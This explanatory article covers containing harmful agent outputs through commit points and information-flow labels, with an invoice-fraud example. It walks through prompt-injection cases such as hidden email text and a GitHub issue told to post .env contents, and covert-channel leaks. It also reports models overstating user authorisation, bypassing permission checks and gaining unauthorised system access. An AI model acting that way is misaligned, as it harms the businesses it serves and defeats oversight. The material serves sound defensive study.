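# Containing a harmful output after it has left the model in agent pipelines

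## Where a model's output goes and where it can still be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs tool calls, which are requests to run a function such as sending an email or reading a file, and the software carries them out and returns the results to the model. Agents now write software, handle office paperwork and help with scientific research. A bad output from an agent can delete a folder or make a bank transfer, whereas a chatbot using the same model would just show someone bad text.

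First-line defences try to keep the model from producing a harmful output by training it to ignore hostile instructions and filtering the text it reads. Second-line defences assume that some harmful outputs will still appear, and try to prevent or limit the damage they cause. They include labels that travel with data, quarantine for untrusted text, sandboxes, holding actions until a check has passed, checks on messages between agents, and ways of undoing damage. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards second-line defences between 2024 and 2026, and notes that their basic structure, a fixed checkpoint outside the system it controls, dates back to 1970s computer security.

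### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Claude Code and OpenClaw are two widely used ones, and as *SkVM* (2026) explains, the model never touches the outside world except through such a program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the loop roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each available tool and its parameters.
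2. The model produces a string of text. Its structure shows whether it is an ordinary reply or a request for a tool, and the harness parses any request into a function name and arguments.
3. The harness runs the function, or declines to.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.

A reply that requests no tool ends the task, and its text goes to the user.

The later sections all depend on step 3. Costa and colleagues make this step precise with a small formal model, which treats the language model as a function from messages and tool descriptions to either a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function that takes the current state of the world, *d*, and some arguments, and returns a new state, *d′*, and a result. The state is not among the language model's inputs or outputs. So in this formalization, the world changes only at the line of the program where the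 harness makes the call, and whoever controls the harness controls that line.

Real harnesses have more steps. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) runs six phases, including a check on whether the conversation has grown long enough to need condensing, and it loads notes from earlier sessions into the prompt before the task begins. Some designers also deliberately slow the loop. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, the model makes exactly one tool call per turn and sees the outcome before choosing the next, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

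### Five destinations for one account number

The example from here on is a company with an office agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent can read the company's mailbox, run code, keep notes between sessions, and send messages to a second agent, the payment agent, which is the only one that can make transfers from the company's bank account. An invoice arrives by mail. The office agent reads it, runs a script that enters it in a table of open invoices, stores a note about the supplier, asks the payment agent to pay, and reports to the bookkeeper. The model has written the wrong bank account number for the supplier into the script, and the later steps copy the number from there.

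An output can go to five places, and this number visits all of them.

The simplest kind of output is a **tool call** with a fixed function and a few arguments. When a payment agent requests a transfer, the amount and account number can be read before the transfer is made.

**Code** is harder to judge in advance. The harness has access to the whole script, but one script may change fifty files or contact a server, and often the only way to learn what it does is to run it.

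A note written to **stored memory** does no harm until the harness loads it into a new session. The agent then pays next month's invoice to the wrong account as well, long after the original email is out of view. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify this kind of persistence as the strongest recent trend in attacks that come in through an agent's user.

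When an agent sends a **message to another agent**, one model's output becomes another model's input. The payment agent has never seen the supplier's mail. It has only a request from another agent, which doesn't show where the number came from. Jing and colleagues note that agents can forward, summarise and amplify such messages and store them in shared memory, so that a local fault becomes a system-wide one. The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, a series of stress tests, include libel passed from agent to agent.

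The last destination is **the answer to the user**. The bookkeeper may copy the new number from it into the accounting system by hand, so it belongs on the list even though it is again only text.

In many harnesses the first four look alike. *Agents' Last Exam* lists running a shell command, starting a sub-agent and reading a file in one set of tools. A check based on the tool's name will therefore treat them alike, although they differ considerably in how much a checker can see beforehand and how long the result lasts.

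### From output to commit

An effect is a change that an output causes outside the model, such as a sent message, a changed file or a payment. Second-line defences act after the model produces an output and before its effect becomes lasting. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "commit" from database engineering to mark the end of this interval. An effect commits when it becomes durable or visible to others, so that the system can no longer simply discard it. A file change commits when it reaches the real working folder rather than a scratch copy, and an email or payment commits when the software sends it.

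They then define a violation in terms of commit. *C* stands for the constraints in force at time *t*: what the user currently wants, what authority the agent has, and what the system's policy permits. The system has failed if any effect *s* commits at a time *t* when *C* does not allow it. On this definition, a model that writes the wrong account number has not yet caused a failure. The constraints that matter are those in force when the effect commits, which may differ from those in force when the model produced the output. If the bookkeeper cancels the payment while it is waiting, the payment is no longer allowed, even if it was allowed when the agent requested it.

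An ordinary harness leaves almost no gap between a model's request and its execution. The software checks or approves the request, runs the tool directly on the real system, and returns the result. Jing and colleagues say that failure begins with systems like this, which treat a model's output as ready to execute. Engineers have to build in a gap long enough to stop a harmful output.

When to intervene is a choice, because waiting provides more evidence but leaves less time to act. Chen and colleagues sort existing mechanisms into five stages: before the model plans, when it requests a tool, while the tool runs, just before results leave the system, and after the effect. Checks at the early stages can prevent damage but have little evidence to use, while later checks can examine what actually happened, sometimes after the damage can no longer be repaired. In their example, an agent investigating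 an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team channel. Reading logs is necessary and posting an update is expected, so each call passes on its own, and the leak is visible only when the calls are considered together. The supplier case is similar, because a transfer to an unfamiliar account is ordinary in a payments department and the evidence that this one is wrong lies several steps earlier.

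### Three ways to get a wrong number

The wrong number can get into the script in three quite different ways.

In the first case, **an outsider causes the harmful output** through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI company's safety report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and sends the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. In the supplier case, a fraudster posing as the supplier writes that the bank details have changed and tells the agent to update its records and pay the new account. Injected text can also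 come from sources other than email. Narisetty and colleagues treat everything except the system's own instructions and the user's direct input as untrusted, including web pages, tool results, the earlier outputs of other agents, and stored memory.

In the second case, **the model made a mistake** without any attack. The company's own supplier register has two firms with similar names, and the model took the account number from the wrong row. Costa and colleagues write about attacks, but they briefly acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, by misreading the user's intention or making needless tool calls, and that the consequences can be much the same as those of an attack.

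In the third, **the model pursued a goal in a way its instructions forbid**. Suppose the office agent may pay only accounts in the register, and a supplier is missing from it on the day the invoice falls due. The model finds an outdated account number in an old company file, adds it to the register, and tells the payment agent that the bookkeeper approved it. Anthropic found similar behaviour while monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. It did these things to finish the user's task, in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Rates can be far higher when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model such a task and records whether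 it strays outside the permitted target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models also gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The cause matters because several of the strongest second-line defences work by tracing untrusted input. They mark the supplier's mail as suspect, extend the mark to anything the agent derives from it, and refuse a payment that depends on marked data. This stops the fraudster's payment. In the other two versions, the wrong number comes from the company's own records, which carry no mark, so these defences miss it. Marking everything the agent does after opening the mail would stop the mistaken payment, but it would also stop every correct one. Chen and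 colleagues state the general principle that a mechanism cannot reliably allow a permitted history and block a forbidden one if the two look identical to it.

This limitation applies only to tracing *untrusted* data. A "secret" mark is attached to the data itself, so it works the same whether the data is sent out by a fraudster, by mistake or by an over-eager model. A cap on transfer size also works in all three cases. A model that has made a mistake has no reason to get around a block, but an over-eager one may look for another route to finish its task, so the defence has to be beyond the agent's control.

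### What training and filters leave over

Harmful outputs may need to be stopped after they leave the model because there is a structural reason to doubt that first-line defences will catch nearly all prompt injections. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a website's visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, which works because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data. A language model reads instructions and data in one stream of ordinary language, with no such grammar, so training can make it better at telling them apart but can't guarantee that it will. Narisetty and colleagues also cite a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who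 knew the defence and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic reports results for Fable 5.1 on a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan, which uses 1,804 attacks that had already worked well across models. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. The best model from any other developer had a rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. But if Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate carried over to real mail, the message to a thousand inboxes would still take over one agent on average.

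A persistent attacker succeeds much more often. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when a filter inspected tool results before the model acted on them. Even with the filter, at least one attack succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and real attackers seldom get 200 tries unnoticed. Without the filter, every successful attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which a safety classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This reflects well on the newer model, but a company running the product is still exposed to attacks on whichever model answers.

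Training also reduces faults of the third kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep its boundaries. This helps when an agent can move money, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on what the agent can move.

### Where the payment could be stopped

Follow the account number once more, this time watching what has already changed at each point.

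1. **The mail arrives in the conversation.** Nothing has changed yet. This point helps only in the fraud version, and a company that stops the payment here by throwing the mail away may lose a genuine invoice with it.
2. **The model asks to run the script.** The harness has the full text of the script, wrong number included, and has not started it.
3. **The script runs.** It changes the invoice table, which the company can restore if it kept the earlier version. Whatever the script sends over the network is gone.
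4. **The office agent asks to store its note.** Before this point the error can end with the session. Afterwards it returns with every new invoice from the supplier.
5. **The request reaches the payment agent.** A second model now looks at the matter, with only the message to judge by unless somebody has arranged for it to see more.
6. **The payment agent requests the transfer.** The amount and the account number stand in the arguments, and the bank has received nothing.
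7. **The transfer waits for release.** Most harnesses have no such point. Where engineers have built one, a checker can look at the whole chain from mail to transfer before any money moves.
8. **The bank accepts the transfer.** The effect has committed. The company can correct its table and its note, but it has to ask for the money back, and the recipient may refuse. The office agent's report reaches the bookkeeper only now, so a person who spots the wrong number in it is too late to prevent the payment.

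## Information-flow control in computer security

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that tracks where data came from, which the data itself may not show. An account number, for example, looks the same whether it came from the supplier register or from a fraudster's mail. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to whatever a program derives from the data, and enforces rules about where the data may go and what it may influence. Researchers worked out the core theory between 1972 and 1982, mostly with shared military computers in mind. Agent defences now use its definitions and have several of the same problems.

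### Confinement and the reference monitor

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. Ordinary access rules can stop the service from opening files the customer never gave it, but they can't stop it from passing the data it needs for its work to the program's owner. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

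Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner reads later. The service can also encode a few bits in the bill it sends. If the system refuses to let one program write to a file that another is reading, the service can signal ones and zeros by opening and closing a file while the owner's program keeps testing whether the file is free. The service can also vary how much it computes and uses the disk, so that another program can pick up the message from the speed of the machine. Lampson called this last leak a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information at all.

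Cutting the service off from every other program would stop the leaks but is impractical, because even reading a disk involves the operating system. Lampson instead requires any program that a confined program calls to be either confined too or trusted. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it.

A year earlier, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, had set out what would justify that trust. Its central idea is the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, handle every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

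Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. The whole operating system could not serve as the checkpoint either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Anderson was also sceptical of testing by hired attackers, because their failure to break in would not show that the system was secure.

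A reference monitor of this kind decides who may open a file but does not track the contents afterwards. Lampson's confinement problem arises after access is granted, because a program that is allowed to read the file could leak what it reads.

### The lattice of labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) provides the mathematics for tracking data. Every object, such as a file, message or single variable, has a label. The relation *A* → *B* means data labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*. Information flows from *x* to *y* whenever *x* affects the value of *y*, even if *x* is not copied to *y*.

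An operator ⊕ gives the label of anything a program computes from several inputs. If the program computes *f*(*x*, *y*) and stores the result in *z*, the rule is:

label(*x*) ⊕ label(*y*) → label(*z*)

Denning showed that consistency nearly determines how → and ⊕ must behave. If data may flow from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, forbidding a direct flow from *x* to *z* would make no sense, so → must be transitive. Both *A* and *B* must be able to flow to the combined label *A* ⊕ *B*, since otherwise a program could remove a restriction by adding zero to a secret number. The combined label should also be the lowest one that meets this condition, because a higher one would forbid flows that the rules allow for each input separately. This label is called the **join**. A finite set of labels with such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest label is a lattice.

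The military levels unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret form the simplest kind of lattice, in which the join of two labels is the higher one. Denning's other example uses sets of categories, and the join is the union of the two sets. Medical data may flow into a file labelled "medical and financial" but not into one labelled only "financial". In both cases, if every operation obeys the rule, any sequence of operations does too, so a checker can examine one operation at a time.

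A system with fixed labels blocks a write that would break the rule, while one with changeable labels allows the write and raises the destination's label to the join of its current label and the data's label. Taint tracking, which passes labels from inputs to derived data while a system runs, takes the second approach.

### Secrecy and integrity as mirror images

Bell and LaPadula (1973) began the best-known model of military secrecy in *Secure Computer Systems*. In this model, a program may read only data at or below its own security level and write only at or above that level. Without the write rule, a program running for a cleared officer could copy a top secret file into an unclassified one, and the read rule would then let everybody read the copy. Denning found this flaw in the published description of ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system with security controls.

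Kenneth Biba, who like Bell and LaPadula worked at the MITRE Corporation, reversed their rules in the mid-1970s to protect integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted.

| | A program may read | A program may write |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | at or below its own level | at or above its own level |
| Integrity (Biba) | at or above its own level | at or below its own level |

Under Biba's rules, a trusted payment program cannot read an untrusted email, and a program that handles untrusted email cannot write to the trusted supplier register.

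In Denning's notation, the two models are the same. A program with label *p* may read *x* only if label(*x*) → *p*, and may write *y* only if *p* → label(*y*). The arrow points towards more secret labels for secrecy and towards less trusted labels for integrity. So the join of two secrecy labels is the more secret one, and the join of two integrity labels is the less trusted one.

A system can also give each object two labels, one for trust and one for secrecy, and join each kind separately when objects are combined. Suppose the office agent's script combines a supplier's mail, which is untrusted but not secret, with the company's register, which is trusted but internal. The resulting table is both untrusted and internal, so the company should check it before using it to make payments and should not send it to outsiders.

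### Noninterference

These rules govern individual reads and writes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead defined security by what people can observe. They treated a computer as a machine that receives a sequence *w* of commands, each from some user. Write out(*w*, *u*) for what user *u* sees after the sequence, and purge(*w*, *G*) for the same sequence with every command from the group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *G′* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*:

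out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*)

Noninterference means that one group, *G′*, sees exactly what it would have seen if another group, *G*, had never used the machine. When the goal is to protect secrets, *G* is the people who handle secret data and *G′* is everyone without clearance. When the goal is to protect integrity, *G* is the outsiders who can send mail to the company and *G′* is the bank, which must receive the same transfers whether or not any outsider wrote.

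This definition is much stronger than a ban on copying an account number out of a mail, because it also forbids a mail from affecting which supplier the company pays first. But it covers only what the function "out" includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that "out" includes everything the system gives its users. If a user can time the machine's responses and the model omits timing, a system may satisfy the definition and still leak information. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside what users can infer by combining facts they are allowed to know.

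### A leak without a copy

Denning called a flow explicit when a program directly transfers data, or something computed from it, to a new place, and implicit when the data determines whether some other operation happens. The standard example, which Denning works through, comes from J. S. Fenton. The variable *a* holds a secret, such as whether the company is about to drop a supplier, and *b* is an output that the supplier can read.

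```
b := false
c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

No line copies *a*. A basic taint tracker passes on labels only when a program copies or computes with data. The four assignments here use only constants, so the tracker leaves everything public.

Fenton's own design, the Data Mark Machine, was more careful. While the program is inside an "if", the machine remembers the label of the condition and joins it to the label of anything the program assigns there. When labels can change, even this fails:

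| | If *a* is true | If *a* is false |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | *b* false, public; *c* false, public | *b* false, public; *c* false, public |
| Line 3 | does not assign; *c* stays false, public | assigns; *c* becomes true, **secret** |
| Line 4 | assigns; *b* becomes true, public | does not assign; *b* stays false, public |

Either way, *b* ends up equal to *a*, with a public label. The tracker updates a label only when an assignment runs, but here the information flows through assignments that don't run. When *a* is true, the assignment to *c* is skipped, so *c* stays false and its label isn't raised.

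The leak depends on labels that can change while the program runs. Fenton proved that with fixed labels, it is enough to check only the assignments that run. If *c* is permanently public, the machine refuses the assignment in line 3, and *b* ends up true whatever *a* was. If *c* is permanently secret, the machine refuses the assignment in line 4, and *b* always stays false. Denning warned that even with fixed labels, a program can leak a number by deliberately causing that many refusals, if the program's owner can read the record of them.

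Another remedy is to check the program before it runs. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, designed a procedure simple enough for most compilers of the time to include. It requires that the label of an "if" condition can flow to the label of every variable that either branch could change, whichever branch runs. For Fenton's program, line 3 requires label(*a*) → label(*c*) and line 4 requires label(*c*) → label(*b*). Together they require label(*a*) → label(*b*), which is false for a secret *a* and a public *b*, so the compiler rejects the program.

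The checker can give this certainty only if it has the whole program in advance, and it also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that sets *b* to 1 in both branches of an "if" on a secret. Goguen and Meseguer similarly complained that flow analysis in general leaves people to examine many potential flows that can never occur.

### Declassification and endorsement

Strict noninterference would rule out much useful software. A login page's output depends on a secret password, because it shows whether a guess was right. A published average salary depends on every salary in it. The company in the invoice example could never pay a new supplier, because every new account number first arrives in mail from an outsider.

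Practical systems need authorised exceptions to information-flow rules. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label, as when a personnel office releases the average salary but not individual salaries. Endorsement relaxes an integrity label. If a bookkeeper confirms a supplier's new bank details by phoning a number already in the register, the company can mark the account number as trusted and use it for a payment.

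McLean (1987) argued for exceptions when discussing the "tranquility principle", which forbids changing the level of an object in use. He pointed out that Bell and LaPadula's model did not include this principle, and that one of the rules in its application to the Multics operating system broke it. McLean thought this understandable, because a model without such exceptions would be too confining. But he also used an imaginary "system Z" to show how bad unlimited exceptions can be. System Z responds to any access request by lowering everything to the lowest level and granting the request, yet it still meets Bell and LaPadula's formal definition of security.

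Exceptions to an information-flow policy need rules of their own. Designers commonly handled them with a "trusted process", a program with permission to break the general policy. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to leave such a program unrestricted, and proposed specifying exactly which influence may pass through which commands. Their relation describing permitted influence is not necessarily transitive, and they meant it to cover policies in which information may cross a boundary only by a specified route. For example, a company could let mail influence the bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper influence payments, while barring mail from influencing payments directly.

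Even under a precise policy, endorsed data is only as reliable as the check used to endorse it. For example, a bookkeeper who verifies a fraudster's account by calling the phone number in the fraudster's mail will endorse that account.

### TaintDroid

TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, is the best-known practical precedent for tracking data through uncertified software. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) built it to find out what apps did with private data after users had given them access. At the time, Android let users decide whether an app could read the phone's location, but did not show them whether the app then sent the location to a weather service or an advertiser.

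TaintDroid marks data at the source, such as the GPS receiver, the address book or the microphone. Every variable can carry up to 32 different marks, so a value derived from both location and contacts can carry both, much like Denning's sets of categories. When marked data reaches the sink, which is the network connection, TaintDroid logs the marks, the app and the destination, but does not block the transmission.

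Earlier systems tracked every machine instruction, which made programs 2 to 20 times slower, not including the slowdown from emulating the computer. Enck and colleagues reduced this slowdown by tracking data less finely where they could. They tracked individual variables inside an app, but gave each message between apps, and each file, a single combined label. They let the operating system's built-in libraries run untracked and labeled the results afterwards.

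| What Enck and colleagues measured | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Processor-heavy benchmark | 14% |
| Memory in the same benchmark | 4.4% |
| Messages between apps | 27% |
| Loading an app | 3% |
| Taking a picture | 29% (about half a second) |

Enck and Gilbert (2014) later reported a higher figure of 32% for a processor-heavy benchmark, though still a negligible slowdown in interactive apps.

For the 2010 study, the researchers chose 30 popular apps at random from 358 that could use the internet as well as the location, camera or microphone. They tested each app by hand, for a little over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections, and a manual check confirmed that all of them carried private data. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes without showing an advertisement. Two sent the phone number and SIM card identifiers to their developers'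 servers, and one did so immediately after installation, before the user had opened it. Altogether, 20 of the 30 apps used private data suspiciously.

This is strong evidence that low-overhead tracking can expose software that handles data carelessly or collects too much of it, but weaker evidence that it works against determined attackers. TaintDroid follows only explicit flows, and Enck and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious app could get data past it through implicit ones. The researchers could not certify the apps in advance because they did not have the source code.

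### Why the theory stayed hard to use

Labels tend to spread in a system where they can change, because ordinary computation can raise a label and only fresh data or a deliberate exception lowers it. This caused a problem in TaintDroid with the IMSI, a 15-digit number that identifies a mobile subscriber. Its first digits stand for the country and the network, and Android constantly uses them as settings when it communicates other data. TaintDroid kept only one label per message, so everything in a message with those digits was labeled private, as was everything derived from it. Enck and colleagues had to switch this source off for their study. Finer tracking would have helped here, but with more runtime overhead. Coarser tracking makes the problem worse. Denning described designs in which a program's label is the join of the labels of everything it has read, so a program that reads one secret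 file marks all its later output as secret.

Denning's model explicitly excludes covert channels, and *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) likewise places them beyond the reach of such access controls. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that they are hard to remove because they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Examples from a guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a US government series on computer security, include filling up a shared table and exploiting the order in which a disk serves requests. Lampson proposed making the confined program's visible behaviour match a pattern the customer has chosen in advance, by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. He admitted that this could be inefficient, and suggested that customers who could tolerate some leakage might just limit its rate. Labels can also create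 a covert channel. If raising a file's label hides the file from a user, its disappearance can be a signal.

Someone has to label the data in information-flow control. Denning's certification requires the programmer to declare a label for every object in the program. TaintDroid avoided most of this work because private data enters a phone through a few well-defined places. But it could not determine which flows were wrong. The researchers checked the 105 flagged connections by hand, using server names and log messages, and judged 37 clearly legitimate, such as sending a location to download a map. Blocking every flagged connection would have stopped the map downloads too.

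Adoption of information-flow control was limited. It did best in organisations that already had formal security levels and could enforce them. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes noninterference as quite successful as a basis for military security policies. The US Department of Defense adopted evaluation criteria for trusted systems in the 1980s. Schafer, who helped develop the criteria, describes both their use and their misuse in a personal account, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*. Researchers also built general-purpose operating systems around Denning's lattice, including Asbestos and HiStar. Mainstream systems mostly relied on access control instead, probably because it requires much less work from programmers and rarely breaks existing software.

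## Labelling data and checking each tool call

Tracking labels through ordinary software is laborious because data passes through many programs that weren't designed to carry labels. In an agent, engineers can add label tracking in one place, the harness. But the harness can't track data inside the model, so its labels are coarser than TaintDroid's.

### Label, propagate, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes that the company developed partly with GitHub, sets out three steps:

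1. Label each piece of data as it enters the context, which is all the text the model currently works from. One label gives its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another its confidentiality (public, private, or a list of permitted readers).
2. Propagate the labels. The harness joins each new label into a running context label, and attaches that label to whatever the model produces next.
3. Check each tool call before it runs. A policy engine outside the model compares the labels with the tool's policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

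The join of two reader lists is their intersection, since only people who may read both sources may read something derived from both.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check as a condition on the context and on each argument *a* of the call. In Denning's notation, where an arrow means that data may flow, it is:

label(context) → limit(tool) and label(*a*) → limit(*a*)

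"Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control" describes two policies as enough for most tools. "Trusted action" permits a call only if the context and the arguments that matter are trusted, which suits payments and deletions. "Permitted flow" lets a tool send data only to people who may read it. A tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of these policies. This lets the user share a private document with someone who couldn't already read it, as long as the context is trusted and so no outsider can have planted the request.

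This exception also lets through a private document that the model sends to the wrong person by mistake. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLOWSH* that removing the exception would catch such leaks but would probably lead to more approval requests.

Some tools read and send data in a single call. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. If the engine checks only the context label before the call, that label doesn't yet cover the ledger, and the email goes out. The engine has to combine the context label with the label of the data the tool is about to read, and check the result.

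### One email marks the whole context

Suppose the company from the invoice example requires a trusted context for any payment. The bookkeeper asks the office agent to deal with today's invoices:

| What the model reads | Its label | Context label afterwards | Payment allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request | trusted, public | trusted, public | yes |
| The supplier register | trusted, private | trusted, private | yes |
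| The supplier's email | untrusted, public | untrusted, private | no |
| The register again | trusted, private | untrusted, private | no |

The email changes the label of everything that follows because the model computes each output from the whole context. It can influence a payment request even if none of its words appear in the request, which is called implicit flow. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which inputs affected a given output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, an output must carry the labels of all the inputs.

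Reading the register again doesn't help, because joining labels never removes a restriction. Kravchenko and colleagues prove more generally that if a call fails because its context is too untrusted or too secret, reading more data will not make it pass. The run stays untrusted until someone endorses the email, or until the developer removes from the context both the email and everything the model wrote after reading it.

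So the engine stops the payment to the account number in the email, whether or not the number is correct. It also stops every other payment of an emailed invoice, including one where the model took the number from the wrong row of the register.

### A public issue and a reply to Marco

In the first of Microsoft's two examples, an outsider opens an issue (a bug report or request) in a company's public GitHub repository and asks for a comment containing information from the company's private repository. A coding agent handles the issue for an employee who can read both repositories. Without a check, the agent can fetch the private content and post it where anyone can see it. Researchers had demonstrated this attack on real coding assistants about a year earlier.

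Reading the issue labels the agent's context untrusted, and reading the private repository labels it private. The policy bars the agent from posting in public when its context has both labels. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, never gets both labels and can finish its task alone.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows a similar attack call by call. Here the issue looks like an ordinary build failure report, but a hidden paragraph at the end tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post the contents as a reply. The engine allows the read but blocks the reply, because the contents are private and the comment tool accepts only public contexts. If the paragraph had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, the integrity label would have stopped the write, because the file-writing tool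 refuses untrusted contexts.

The second example has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco has written to ask about them, but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the intersection, so the agent can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

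The same rule stops the agent from replying to Priya on its own, even to say thank you for the figures, because it has also read Marco's email and the label covers what the reply might contain. An agent that opened a fresh context for each email would avoid this problem, and would have no sales figures to leak when it answered Marco.

### How labels and policies travel

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server offers tools and a client, usually the harness, calls them. Labels are useful only if they are passed between the client and the server. Microsoft's prototypes put them in `_meta`, a general-purpose field in MCP messages, in both the client's calls and the server's results. A path notation lets one label cover a whole call and a different one cover a single argument. One sample call posts a message to a Teams channel. Its context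 is labelled untrusted and public, while the message text is labelled trusted and readable only by two named people.

Policies travel in the same field when a server lists its tools. The prototypes write them in Rego, a language for access rules. The sample policy for the Teams tool works like this:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, look up who is in the channel at the moment. If all of them may read the text, allow the message.
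3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the people who would newly see the text.

A company could write a similar policy for payments that looks up the supplier's account number in the register and allows a transfer only if the numbers match. This would allow payment of most genuine invoices, although the amount would still come from the email.

Clients that don't recognize these labels ignore them. This keeps old software working, but a label protects nobody unless the client enforces it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) makes the same point about `_meta` in general.

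The Model Context Protocol defines four optional hints about a tool's risks. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Microsoft suggests using them where nobody has written labels. An engine could allow read-only tools that stay within a closed system, ask the user about destructive ones, and treat results from the outside world as untrusted. But many servers ship without the hints, and a server can describe a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The protocol's maintainers therefore tell clients to distrust hints from servers they don't already trust, and to rely on other controls for guarantees. A proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft in March 2026.

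### What the prototypes covered

The 2026 prototypes put the pieces in place for some tools and left large gaps:

| Component | What it added | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Labels on tool results | Separate labels for the parts of a result |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | A context label, and checks on selected GitHub tools | Checks on the remaining tools and on all other MCP servers |
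| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Labels, checks and approval requests for any tool the developer annotates | Versions for languages other than Python |
| An open-source gateway | Labels and policies for servers that have none | Ready-made settings for most servers |

Copilot CLI's support was experimental and off by default. For every tool, the gateway needs a description of its output, a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and a policy. Supplying these takes the same labour that held back information-flow control in ordinary software, although here the labour grows with the number of tools rather than the size of the programs behind them.

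In the Agent Framework, a developer labels the tools that bring data in and can put two optional limits on the tools that act. One blocks the tool when the context is untrusted, and the other caps how secret the context may be. Microsoft's documentation also describes a dry-run mode, which tracks labels but blocks nothing, so a team can see what a policy would block before turning it on.

### One label or many

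GitHub's server gives each tool result a single label, even when the result lists issues from ten repositories. If one of those repositories is private, the whole list is labelled private. *Package ifc*, the documentation of the server's labelling code on pkg.go.dev, explains that the result arrives as one block of text, and once its items are in the model's context, the model can copy any of them anywhere. It adds that a separate "public" label on one item would tempt people to release it, even though it had arrived alongside private data.

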